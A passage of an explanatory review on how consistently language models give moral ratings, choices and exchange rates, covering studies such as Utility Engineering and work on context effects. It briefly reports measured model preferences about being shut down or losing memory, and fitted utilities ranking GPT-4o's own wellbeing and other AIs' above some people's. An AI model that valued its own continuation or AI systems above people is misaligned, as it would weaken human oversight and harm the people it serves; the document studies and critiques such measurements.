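Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings had a correlation of .97 with people's moral ratings and only .05 with grammar, so bad grammar barely affected them. Moral content did distort the grammar ratings.

Something similar happened with economic value when the sentences mentioned a cheap or expensive background object, such as a watch. The correlation between moral and economic ratings was .73 for Qwen2.5 7B and .46 for GPT-5.4 nano, although the objects' real prices were unrelated to the morality of the acts. Proprietary models didn't show the effect for grammar, but some showed it for economic value.

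When Cho and colleagues reversed the internal activity associated with morality in open models, the models' ratings of different kinds of value became less entangled. This suggests that these models partly rely on a general sense of good and bad when they rate things other than morality, so their moral scores may partly reflect that sense too. The test sentences can't rule this out, because donating a kidney is good both morally and in general, and selling fake cancer medicine is bad in both senses.

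This is a problem for anyone who asks a model to score options on several considerations and then adds up the scores. If an option's moral badness also lowers its score for cost, the total includes the same fault twice. The same could happen with honesty and avoiding harm, which are more closely related than morality and grammar, but Cho and colleagues did not test whether models keep moral considerations apart.

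### When should the answer change?

A model's moral rating should depend on some changes in context but not others. A useful check is whether anyone could give the change as a reason for judging differently. For example, many moral views allow someone to judge differently because the child involved is their own, but nobody could justify a different rating by pointing out that the choice was labeled "option B".

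*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) blurs this distinction. The study gave three small models four scenarios with nine questions each, three written from the standpoint of each of three ethical theories. It then translated the written answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions within each set of three. The headline contradiction rate is up to 78%, but that is seven of nine pairs of answers in a single scenario. Across all the results, 19 of 108 pairs were contradictory, or 18%.

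Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the questions in a set were not equivalent. In one scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband. One question presents lying to her as a violation of a universal duty and ends with "Is this morally correct?" Another presents telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above protecting her, and ends with the same words. The questions concern opposite acts and offer different arguments, so a model could reasonably answer them differently.

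Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested both kinds of change on the Reddit posts:

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Could it justify a different verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial edit to the text | 7.5% | No |
| Hint about who is to blame | 10.8% | Sometimes |
| Same instructions, moved to the system message | 22.5% | No |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% | Not by itself |
| Post retold from another point of view | 24.3% | Arguably |

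The hints included lines such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", which is weak evidence about what happened. Retelling the post removed the forum's language and sometimes put the story in the third person. A model might reasonably give more weight to a neutral narrator than to someone defending their own conduct, so some of the resulting changes in verdict may be sensible. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put them, is no reason to change a verdict, yet it changed about twice as many verdicts as the hints did.

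The real gap is probably smaller than that, because the researchers tested the changes to the instructions on a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. Reasoning models changed their verdicts too. Four of them, tested on the same sample, changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, focused on wording changes that might be relevant to the moral judgment. In one scenario, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They made the hostages members of "your family", described terrified screams, or stated that the killing would prevent greater loss of life. To reduce the effect of format, they averaged each model's answers over three question forms, both orders of the options and ten repetitions.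 Averaged across 22 models, most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the moral rule.

In a survey of 132 participants, people's ratings shifted about as much as the models' did, but different changes affected them most. Making the victims family members shifted people's ratings the most (12.2 points), followed by adding emotional detail (10.5) and stating the consequences explicitly (8.3), while most models responded most to the consequences. Whether either pattern is right depends on one's moral views. Someone who thinks every life counts equally would reject the effect of family, and a vivid description of screams may add nothing to what a reader already knew about the hostages' situation.

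Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes as a control. Random variation wouldn't push nearly every model in the same direction, so the shifts are probably real. But without that control, we can't tell how much of the 5 to 15 points comes from the moral reasons and how much from the extra words.

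## Do different ways of asking for a number agree?

Asking for a different kind of answer is a stricter test than rewording the question. Researchers can ask a model to rate each of two outcomes, to choose between them, or to say how many of one would be as bad as one of the other. If the model has a single valuation, all three answers should follow from it. People often fail this test, as they did with the bets and the traffic programmes, so models would not be unusual if they failed it too.

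Suppose a model rates one death as equally bad as 5 lost limbs, and one lost limb as equally bad as 40 broken arms. One death should then be as bad as 5 × 40 = 200 broken arms. If the model gives 90 when asked directly, its answers conflict. At a rate of 200, it should prevent one death rather than 150 broken arms, but at a rate of 90, it should prevent the broken arms.

The multiplication assumes that five lost limbs are five times as bad as one. A model that rated them only 2.25 times as bad could give all three answers consistently, because 2.25 × 40 = 90. Researchers can avoid this assumption by asking how many broken arms are as bad as *five* lost limbs. The answer should match the number for one death, because the model's earlier answer equated one death with five lost limbs.

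Ratings, which may give only the order of two acts, allow a weaker check: the model should choose the act it rates higher.

### Pricing flights, apartments and hotels

Ford and colleagues ran the most careful version of this test, a pricing study that covered six models. Their *item queries* ask for the most a customer would pay for one item, without showing a price. Their *offer-pair queries* show two items with their prices and ask how much to raise or lower the second price to make the customer indifferent between them.

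Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360. In response to item queries, a model gives $300 as the most the customer would pay for A and $420 for B. A is priced $80 below the customer's maximum and B $60 below, so B is the worse offer by $20, and the answer to the offer-pair query should be −$20. If the model gives +$15 instead, the results from the two formats differ by $35 and favour different flights.

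If U(x) is the dollar value of item x, an offer of x at price p is worth U(x) − p. With a second item y offered at price q, the offer-pair answer should be [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Ford and colleagues checked the answers in three ways:

1. **Best-fitting values.** They found the set of dollar values, one for each item, that came closest to reproducing all of a model's average answers, and measured the remaining error. Each item could have any value, so a failure can't be blamed on a bad formula for combining price, travel time and airline. They then simulated answers that fitted one set of values perfectly apart from random variation, to see whether chance could produce an error as large.
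2. **The path test.** If offer B is worth $30 more than A, and C is worth $50 less than B, then C should be worth $20 less than A. The researchers compared the sum of the steps with the model's direct answer about A and C.
3. **The query-type test.** They compared each offer-pair answer with the answer implied by two item queries, as in the flight example.

Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The table shows how often the answers differed by more than chance would readily explain. A reversal means the model clearly favoured different offers under the two query types.

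| Model | Query types disagreed | Query types reversed the preferred offer | Path test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

A disagreement can be statistically clear but too small to matter. GPT-5.5's answers to the two types of query disagreed in 40 of 48 comparisons but favoured different offers in only one.

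Qwen is probably not the most consistent of the six models, even though it did best on the first check. The researchers ran that check separately for nine combinations of product and customer. For the other five models, no single set of values fitted the answers in any combination, while for Qwen the researchers could rule out a good fit in only four. But Qwen's remaining error was the largest of the six for both flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied so much from run to run that a real mismatch was harder to detect.

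For flights and apartments, the remaining error averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price, depending on the model. For hotels, it was between 18.9% and 44.9%. Models aren't necessarily worse at pricing hotels, because a close fit was much easier to get for flights. The hotel questions covered only three rooms, at prices from $100 to $1,000 a night, so the researchers had only three values they could adjust to fit 23 average answers. For flights, they had 19 values to fit 38 answers.

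In another experiment, the researchers split a change in one feature, such as floor space or travel time, into smaller and smaller steps. With two steps, GPT-OSS 120B's answer for the whole change differed from the sum of its answers for the steps by 8.3% of the price on average. With 16 steps, the difference was 36.2%. The gap also grew for the other five models, to between 10.5% and 17.1%. The experiment used only four such changes, so the exact figures are uncertain. The growing gap is still a warning for anyone who multiplies moral exchange rates together, because their errors multiply too. If a model overstates each of four rates by 10%, the product will be 46% too high.

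The study used one wording for each type of query, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording. The offer-pair query also shows two prices, which might influence the answer, while the item query shows none. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether people would be any more consistent.

### Why there is no moral dollar

These results all concern prices, and Ford and colleagues had to assume that an extra dollar makes every offer worse by the same amount, regardless of the item or its price. Economists call this *quasi-linearity* in money. The assumption is reasonable for small price differences, but it fails for a customer who cannot spend more than $400.

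Moral outcomes have no obvious unit like the dollar. Researchers could use broken arms as the unit and ask a model how many added broken arms would make one option as bad as another. This would work only if every broken arm counted equally, whatever else was at stake, and if some number of them could be as bad as a death. Many people would reject the second condition, and a model that also rejected it would fail the test without contradicting itself. The price results therefore show that models can give inconsistent valuations even when the unit is clear, but they don't show how inconsistent the same models' moral valuations are.

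Researchers can also infer a price from choices without asking for one. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs that differed in price, view, floor and other features. It then estimated how much each feature affected the choice and converted the effect into money. The method gave interpretable prices for larger models but failed for smaller ones, which tended to pick the first room regardless of its features or seemed to prefer paying more. A natural next test would be to compare these inferred prices with the prices the model states for the same rooms, which neither study did.

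### When a higher score loses the comparison

A similar test, without money, uses language models as judges of answers. If a judge gives one answer a 4 and another a 3, it should prefer the first when it sees them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 10,800 pairs of answers to general questions and instructions. It counted a conflict when the higher-scoring answer did not win the comparison, or when two answers had equal scores but one won. On a 1-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's scores and comparisons conflicted for 27.95% of pairs. The rate was 23.32% for Llama-3.1-70B and 36.65% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

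Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to the coarse scale. A judge may have to give two answers a 4 even if it slightly favors one, and the tied scores then conflict with its choice of the better answer.

Their remedy uses the probabilities the judge assigns to each score. Suppose the judge gives answer X a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and answer Y a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. The judge also scores on a scale of up to 100 points, and the researchers convert those scores back to the original scale.

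The remedy reduced conflicts to 14.89% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, a drop of about a third, and to 22.60% for GPT-4o, a drop of about a fifth. Before the remedy, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason like the larger model DeepSeek-R1 had conflicts in 58.75% of pairs, compared with 29.73% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge.

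These judges were grading the quality of answers, but a moral rating from 1 to 7 has the same rounding problem. An evaluator who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate the same quantity by asking for the rating many times and averaging the results. This recovers small differences that a single rating hides, but it won't help if the model weighs things differently when it scores one option than when it compares two.

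### Accepting an option and choosing it

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) compared formats on moral questions, using 1,079 dilemmas based on Moral Foundations Theory. The theory traces moral judgments to six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each dilemma had one option for each concern. In one dilemma, a manager discovers a security flaw in the company's software. The care option is to warn all users at once, the loyalty option is to fix the flaw within the team first, and the sanctity option is to stop all other projects and "cleanse" the software.

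Models saw the options one at a time and said whether they would take each. They also chose from sets of two, three and six. GPT-4o's answers looked like this:

| Concern | Accepted when shown alone | Chosen from all six |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 91% | 29% |
| Sanctity | 83% | 7% |
| Liberty | 77% | 18% |
| Authority | 76% | 9% |
| Fairness | 68% | 33% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 4% |

The large fall from 83% to 7% for sanctity is not a contradiction. The manager can both stop other projects and warn the users, so a model can sensibly accept both actions and still rate the warning as more important. The figures in the right-hand column also add up to 100% across six options, so most of them must be low.

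The change of order is more interesting, because fairness moves from fifth place to first. Even a perfectly consistent model could produce this change. The two acceptance rates imply that the model would accept the sanctity option but not the fairness one in at least 15% of the dilemmas, and a consistent model would choose sanctity over fairness in all of those. When GPT-4o had to choose between just these two, it chose sanctity in 38% of the dilemmas, well above that minimum.

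The results for loyalty are harder to excuse. GPT-4o chose loyalty over care in 13% of dilemmas when those were the only options, but chose loyalty in 27% when liberty was added as a third. A model that ranks loyalty first of the three must also rank it above care, so GPT-4o gave conflicting answers in at least 14% of the dilemmas. Jotautaitė and colleagues rated it the most consistent of their nine models. Its three-way choices were closer to an even split, so it may have chosen more haphazardly among three options than between two. That would still be a problem for anyone who measured its values with three-way choices.

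Acceptance rates also partly measure how readily a model agrees to anything. GPT-4 accepted the sanctity option in 91% of dilemmas and Claude-3 in 37%, but each chose it from the full set of options in 7%. An evaluator who used only acceptance rates would report a large difference in values between these models that does not appear when they choose from the full set.

GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, and the researchers say it was difficult to make all six options equally compelling. The low figures for sanctity and loyalty may therefore partly reflect weak options. A weak option does not explain why the same loyalty option did better against two alternatives than against one.

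### Short choices and long arguments

People often ask a model for advice and get several paragraphs back, while most tests of its values require a single letter or number. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, checked whether the two kinds of answer express the same priorities. They tested five families of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

For short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. One dilemma asks whether Emma should disclose her health status. Disclosing it fits values such as honesty and courage, while withholding it fits privacy and independence. The researchers treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and updated every value's rating with a method designed to rank players of online team games. A value that is often on the winning side gets a high rating.

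For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemmas and were told to put the arguments that reflected their own values first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier on average counted as more important. The researchers therefore inferred both sets of numbers, although telling the models to order their arguments comes close to asking for a stated ranking.

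The two rankings correlated only weakly, though training the models to be assistants modestly strengthened the correlation. The rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with the ranking from 5.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from the measurement. A model might open with the argument that is easiest to explain, so the value that most often appears first may not be the one that decides a dilemma. Some models also ordered values differently when they answered the same question again, which limits how well their long answers could match anything else.

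Newer models did much better in a similar comparison. Huang asked them to state a decision on each moral dilemma in their own words, and had a separate model record which course of action they chose. The models committed to one course in 97.5% of responses. The stances in these free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with those in the models' numerical ratings. They agreed equally well with the yes/no answers once Huang had balanced opposite phrasings of the question.

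This correlation is the best evidence that a moral rating and a moral decision can express the same judgment. However, the ratings were averaged over 24 forms of the question, and a single rating would probably match less well. The dilemmas were also well known, so the models may have seen them in training. A high correlation means that the models leaned the same way on the same dilemmas in both formats, but it does not show whether they would give the same exchange rate twice.

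### Asking for moral exchange rates directly

No published study appears to have asked language models for exchange rates between deaths and injuries in more than one format. The example with 90 and 200 broken arms is therefore still hypothetical.

Several studies come close to testing this. *Utility Engineering* derives exchange rates between lives in different countries from forced choices, but doesn't compare them with rates that the model states. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) uses rating scales for the same countries. Models rated lives more equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy of countries appeared on a four-point scale without one. The four-point scale has no option for rating lives as equally valuable, and models often choose such an option when they have it. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), between 48.2% and 100% of answers to general questions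 about values were "equal" or "depends".

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) calculates what it calls moral exchange rates between the concerns of Moral Foundations Theory. In one example, raising the intensity of loyalty by one step changed a model-based score by the same amount as 1.57 steps of care. These rates also come from fitting a formula to comparisons, rather than from asking the models how much loyalty is worth.

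The study closest to the missing one concerns how models value outcomes for themselves. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing one. Each model faced every outcome in five formats, five times each:

- a forced choice between two outcomes;
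- a points game in which one option carries a cost that rises in numbered steps;
- the same game with the cost described in words;
- a direct request for an exchange rate;
- a prediction of what the model itself would choose.

Hung then asked how much of the difference between models stayed the same across formats. If one model really gives more weight to keeping its memory than another does, that difference should appear in every format. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished the models was stable across formats. The other 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. In simulated data where format had no effect, this second share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases.

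Five formats together had a reliability of only 0.348, which is a signal-to-error ratio of 0.348/0.652, or about 0.53. A reliability of 0.80 needs a ratio of 4, about 7.5 times as high. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of formats, so a researcher would need about 38 formats to reach 0.80.

The 87.6% covers only differences between models, so if shutdown came out worst for every model in every format, that agreement would not count towards consistency. Giving up points in a game is also a different act from naming an exchange rate, and a model could reasonably treat the two differently. Hung used one version of each format, so the measured effect of a format includes the effect of its particular wording.

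The results also don't transfer easily to moral questions about other people. A model's training text contains much more about death and injury than about what a language model should want for itself, so its answers about injuries might be more settled. Those answers could also be difficult to get. Hung's request for an exchange rate produced a usable answer 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the game with costs described in words. Three of the eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers across the formats to stay in the main analysis.

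## What do the exchange rates inferred from model choices measure?

Researchers can infer an exchange rate from a model's choices when the model won't state one. *Utility Engineering* collected forced choices from 23 models and calculated, among other things, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a number GPT-4o never stated itself. The utilities fitted to its choices are fairly robust, but their conversion into numbers of lives is fragile.

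### From choices to utilities

The study covered 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Each question described two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments the researchers asked a model each question ten times. They also showed each pair in both orders, to offset any bias towards one letter.

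The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers compared only some of them. A program chose the pairs in rounds, favouring those whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far. Comparing outcomes with very different utilities adds little information because the answer is predictable.

To turn the choices into numbers, the researchers used a *Thurstonian model*, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome o varies randomly from one answer to the next around an average:

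U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

Here N stands for a normal distribution (a bell curve), μ(o) is the average utility of the outcome, and σ²(o) is its variance, which says how much the utility fluctuates. The language model picks x over y whenever x happens to have the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities fluctuate independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, and the probability of picking x is

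P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 0.6 and a gift of $10 has −0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is 1.0/√1.0 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the language model should pick the kayak 84% of the time.

Fitting reverses this calculation by estimating the averages and variances from the observed percentages. The averages are the fitted utilities. If no set of numbers reproduces the percentages well, the choices don't follow a single ranking.

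### Does coherence grow with scale?

The researchers tested how consistent the choices were by drawing random triples of outcomes and calculating the probability of a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

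Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately. The larger models' utilities for lotteries came closer to what decision theory requires. For example, a lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between the utility of $100 and the utility of nothing. The lottery result matters for exchange rates because they depend on the distances between utilities.

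*Utility Engineering* concludes from these trends that models develop coherent value systems and that coherence grows with scale. Its figures mostly measure scale by a model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

Greater decisiveness alone couldn't have produced the fall in cycles, because a model that gave a fixed but arbitrary answer to every pair would still have cycles in about a quarter of triples. So the larger models' choices do follow an order. But many of the 500 outcomes are easy to order, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. A model could order these correctly by learning which events people generally consider good. A stricter test would use moral options that are close in value. Utilities also became more similar as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data.

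The study's largest models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the trend covers models up to that year.

### From utilities to numbers of lives

To calculate exchange rates, the researchers included outcomes that differed only in quantity, such as saving different numbers of people from the same country. Each quantity got its own fitted utility. They then drew a curve through the utilities for each country or group X:

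U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. The *intercept* b_X is the utility of one life, because ln(1) = 0. The *slope* a_X determines how much utility rises with quantity. Every tenfold increase in N adds the same amount of utility, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

An exchange rate compares the quantities of two things that have equal utility. If ten lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another, the rate is ten to one. This method does not need a true zero for utility, because it never divides one utility by another.

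The curves mostly fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely, and the researchers dropped any group whose average squared error was above 0.05. Besides the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, they calculated a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. The rates also placed GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

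### How a small shift changes the rate

Take two countries, P and Q, whose curves have the same slope a. One life in P has utility b_P, and N lives in Q have utility a ln(N) + b_Q. Setting these equal and solving for N gives the number of lives in Q that match one life in P:

N = exp((b_P − b_Q) / a)

The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to the gap between the intercepts. With a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 1.15, the rate is exp(2.3), or about 10. If the gap changes by 0.45, the rate changes by a factor of exp(0.9), or about 2.5. The table shows what this means for choices, assuming that the utility of one life has a variance of 1 in both countries.

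| Gap between the curves | How often the model saves one person in P over one person in Q | Lives in Q that match one life in P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 69% | 4 |
| 1.15 | 79% | 10 |
| 1.60 | 87% | 25 |

A change of ten percentage points in the model's choices is therefore the difference between an exchange rate of 4 and one of 10. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* run from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.45 is less than a tenth of their range.

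The exchange rate depends just as much on the slope. Halving the slope squares the rate, so a rate of 10 becomes 100 even though the gap between the countries hasn't changed. A model that mildly favours one country and barely responds to the number of lives will therefore appear to value people extremely unequally. Its rate partly measures its insensitivity to numbers, which people also show.

The slope is hard to estimate because models nearly always prefer to save more people from the same group. When Zhou and Ackerman refitted utilities of this kind, the rank correlation between the number saved and the utility averaged 0.9998. This supports the estimated order, but if a model picks ten lives over one every time, its choices show only that the difference in utility is large. The exact size must be inferred from comparisons with other outcomes, where the model's answers are more mixed,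 and from the assumption that utilities fluctuate along a bell curve.

When two countries have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on the number of lives. Suppose Q keeps its slope of 0.5 but P has a slope of 0.6, again with a gap of 1.15. One life in P still matches 10 in Q, but 100 lives in P match about 2,500 in Q, or about 25 for each life in P. *Utility Engineering* gives each group its own slope but combines comparisons in both directions into one figure, which doesn't show whether the rate changes with quantity.

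These calculations show why robust utilities don't guarantee robust exchange rates. The researchers repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long extracts from software projects. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, and changing the temperature gave correlations above 0.99. But suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording moves each country's curve up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The old and new utilities would still have a correlation of about 0.98, but the gap between two countries would typically change by 0.28. With a slope of 0.5, that change would multiply or divide the exchange rate by about 1.8.

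### The same outcomes in a different task

People rarely ask a model to compare two states of the world without a surrounding task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences change when the comparison is part of a task. They used five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral context with no writing task. A line before the two options named the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within that task and then choose A or B.

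Five models made more than 1.2 million decisions in two experiments. One tested their preferences among 15 countries, with questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The other used 50 outcomes, most similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. They included receiving or owning money, averting one death in each of seven world regions, saving 100 animals of various species, and nuclear war.

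In the experiment with 50 outcomes, the broad order held. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96. The finer order was less stable, and exchange rates varied a lot:

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two contexts | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest, for the median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
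| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47 |

The left-hand figures count only statistically significant changes, one of which could matter to a safety evaluator. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above averting one death. It did so for six of the seven regions in the essay, two in the video script, and none in the other contexts.

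The figure of 2.47 is not an estimate of how far GPT-4o's rate of ten to one would move, because Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate differently. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide the utility of one outcome by that of another. If averting a death has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, the rate is 2.

Dividing this way also produces extreme results when an outcome is nearly neutral. If its utility moves from 0.1 to 0.2, every rate with it in the denominator halves. This probably explains much of the variation at the top end, where the rates for a tenth of pairs differed by a factor of about 22 or more, averaged over the models. Rates against $1 million or $100 million are easier to trust if those sums are far from "no change". The rate between a human life and these sums still varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

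Comparing the largest of five rates with the smallest also exaggerates the effect of context, because random error would spread the rates out even if context made no difference. An error of 0.2 in the logarithm of each rate would alone typically make the largest about 1.6 times the smallest. The average difference between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55 for the median pair.

Trhlik and colleagues did run controls for rewording and temperature, but only in the experiment on countries, and only with Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether each change altered the model's choices between countries:

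| Change | Comparisons with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Different task context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrased instructions | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Different temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of comparisons should reach significance by chance at the threshold they used, so temperature had no detectable effect and paraphrasing had at most a small one. Context clearly mattered more than either for this model's preferences among countries. The same probably holds for exchange rates, but without a paraphrase control on the 50 outcomes, we can't say how much of the 2.47 rewording alone would have produced.

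The models also reasoned at length before choosing, whereas *Utility Engineering* asked for a single letter. When the researchers removed Qwen3 30B's reasoning, the variation for its median pair fell from a factor of 2.33 to 1.36, but its rate between money and a human life still varied by a factor of 1.79.

These results are compatible with the stability that *Utility Engineering* found after long software extracts, because those extracts had nothing to do with the choice, while a Reddit post or a school essay implies an audience for it. Such text may have changed what the model treated as better, or only its prediction of what a reader of that kind of text would expect. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

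Their results complicate the claim about scale. The smallest model was the least sensitive to context, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. A more capable model may be more consistent within one context and also adapt more to a new one. Five models from four developers are weak evidence for a trend, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that coherent answers to neutral questions will carry over to other tasks. The neutral context produced the second most divergent rankings, after Reddit, so it was not an average of the others.

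### Does forced choice create the preference?

Someone who values all lives equally still has to pick an option in a forced choice, and a researcher who collects enough of these picks may infer a ranking that the person would reject. Critics of *Utility Engineering* argue that its exchange rates arose this way.

The rating-scale experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation* supports this objection. When the scale had a neutral midpoint ("No preference"), GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score. Without the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared. The researchers conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format of the question.

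*Utility Engineering* argues that its method already allows for indifference. The researchers present each pair of outcomes in both orders. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" both times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so the Thurstonian model gives both outcomes the same utility. An indifferent model should therefore have an exchange rate of one to one, even when researchers force it to choose.

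When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers interpret "always A" as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference. They add that utilities fit many models' choices much better after averaging over both orders.

The better fit is weak evidence for that reading, because averaging would also improve the fit if the pull towards "A" were a plain bias that decides the answer whenever two options are close. The bias could even hide a real preference. A model that slightly prefers the car, but has a stronger pull towards "A", will pick "A" both times and look indifferent. Still, the reply answers the simplest form of the objection. Forcing a choice does not by itself turn indifference into a rate of ten to one, so GPT-4o's choices must have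 leaned in a consistent direction.

That lean may not reflect a difference in value, since someone who values two lives equally might still break every tie in favour of the poorer country. The Thurstonian model infers a larger difference in utility from more consistent choices, so it would give a large difference here too. Choices between unequal numbers of lives can reveal a tie-breaking rule, because the rule should no longer apply once one more life is at stake on the other side. If GPT-4o picks one Japanese life over two American lives, tie-breaking alone can't explain the choice.

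This check requires the tested numbers to be close together. Suppose a researcher tests only 1, 10 and 100 lives, and the model always saves the larger number and breaks ties in favour of P. One life in P then ranks above one life in Q but below ten lives in Q. Any exchange rate between 1 and 10 is compatible with these choices, but the fitted curve will give only one of them.

The experiment with the neutral option is also incomplete, because it averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. It shows that GPT-4o treats nationality as irrelevant when it can give a neutral answer, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o would choose between nine American lives and one Japanese life with "No preference" available. Choosing the nine would count strongly against a rate of ten to one, while choosing the one would suggest that the bias is real and that the neutral option had concealed it.

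The wording of the question adds another ambiguity. The model is asked which state of the world it prefers, and the description of a state can imply more than the number of lives saved. For example, news that 100 people in Switzerland have been rescued from famine implies that Switzerland has a famine. A model could rank that below the rescue of 100 people in a country with frequent famines without valuing Swiss lives less. The fitted utility covers everything the description implies, but calculating an exchange rate between lives treats all of it as the value of the lives.

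### Has the model endorsed the rate?

When a model writes that one death is as bad as 500 broken legs, it has at least produced the number itself, and someone can ask it to defend or revise it. GPT-4o only answered "A" or "B", and the researchers inferred the exchange rate from those answers. They chose the bell curve, the logarithm, the set of outcomes and the cutoff for a poor fit, and different choices could have given a different rate.

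GPT-4o's answers to direct questions may contradict the fitted rate, but that doesn't refute it. People's choices can also reveal a bias they sincerely reject, which an evaluator who only asked direct questions would miss. But an economist who infers a price for human life from someone's choice of car hasn't shown that the buyer accepts it. The buyer may never have thought about the tradeoff, and might choose a different car on hearing the figure.

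It is also unclear how well fitted rates predict behaviour outside the forced-choice format. In one test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well below the accuracy of fitted utilities on further forced choices, and the fire was hypothetical. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also did not work harder for outcomes with high utility.

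The ten-to-one rate is best understood as a summary of how GPT-4o answered one kind of question in 2025. It is reasonable evidence that those answers leaned against Americans, but how strongly they leaned is much less certain. A charity that used GPT-4o to divide a medical budget between countries could not assume that the model would apply the same rate.

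## Do a model's moral choices fit a single ranking?

Fitted utilities and value weights both assume that a model's options can be ordered from better to worse, which is impossible if its judgments form a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give the example of a language model that must choose one of three military targets. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, then a wrongness score u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). A's score would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible even if the model has good reasons for each judgment.

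A model's answers to the same question vary, which makes cycles harder to find. Researchers first have to decide how much variation, and what kind, is consistent with a ranking.
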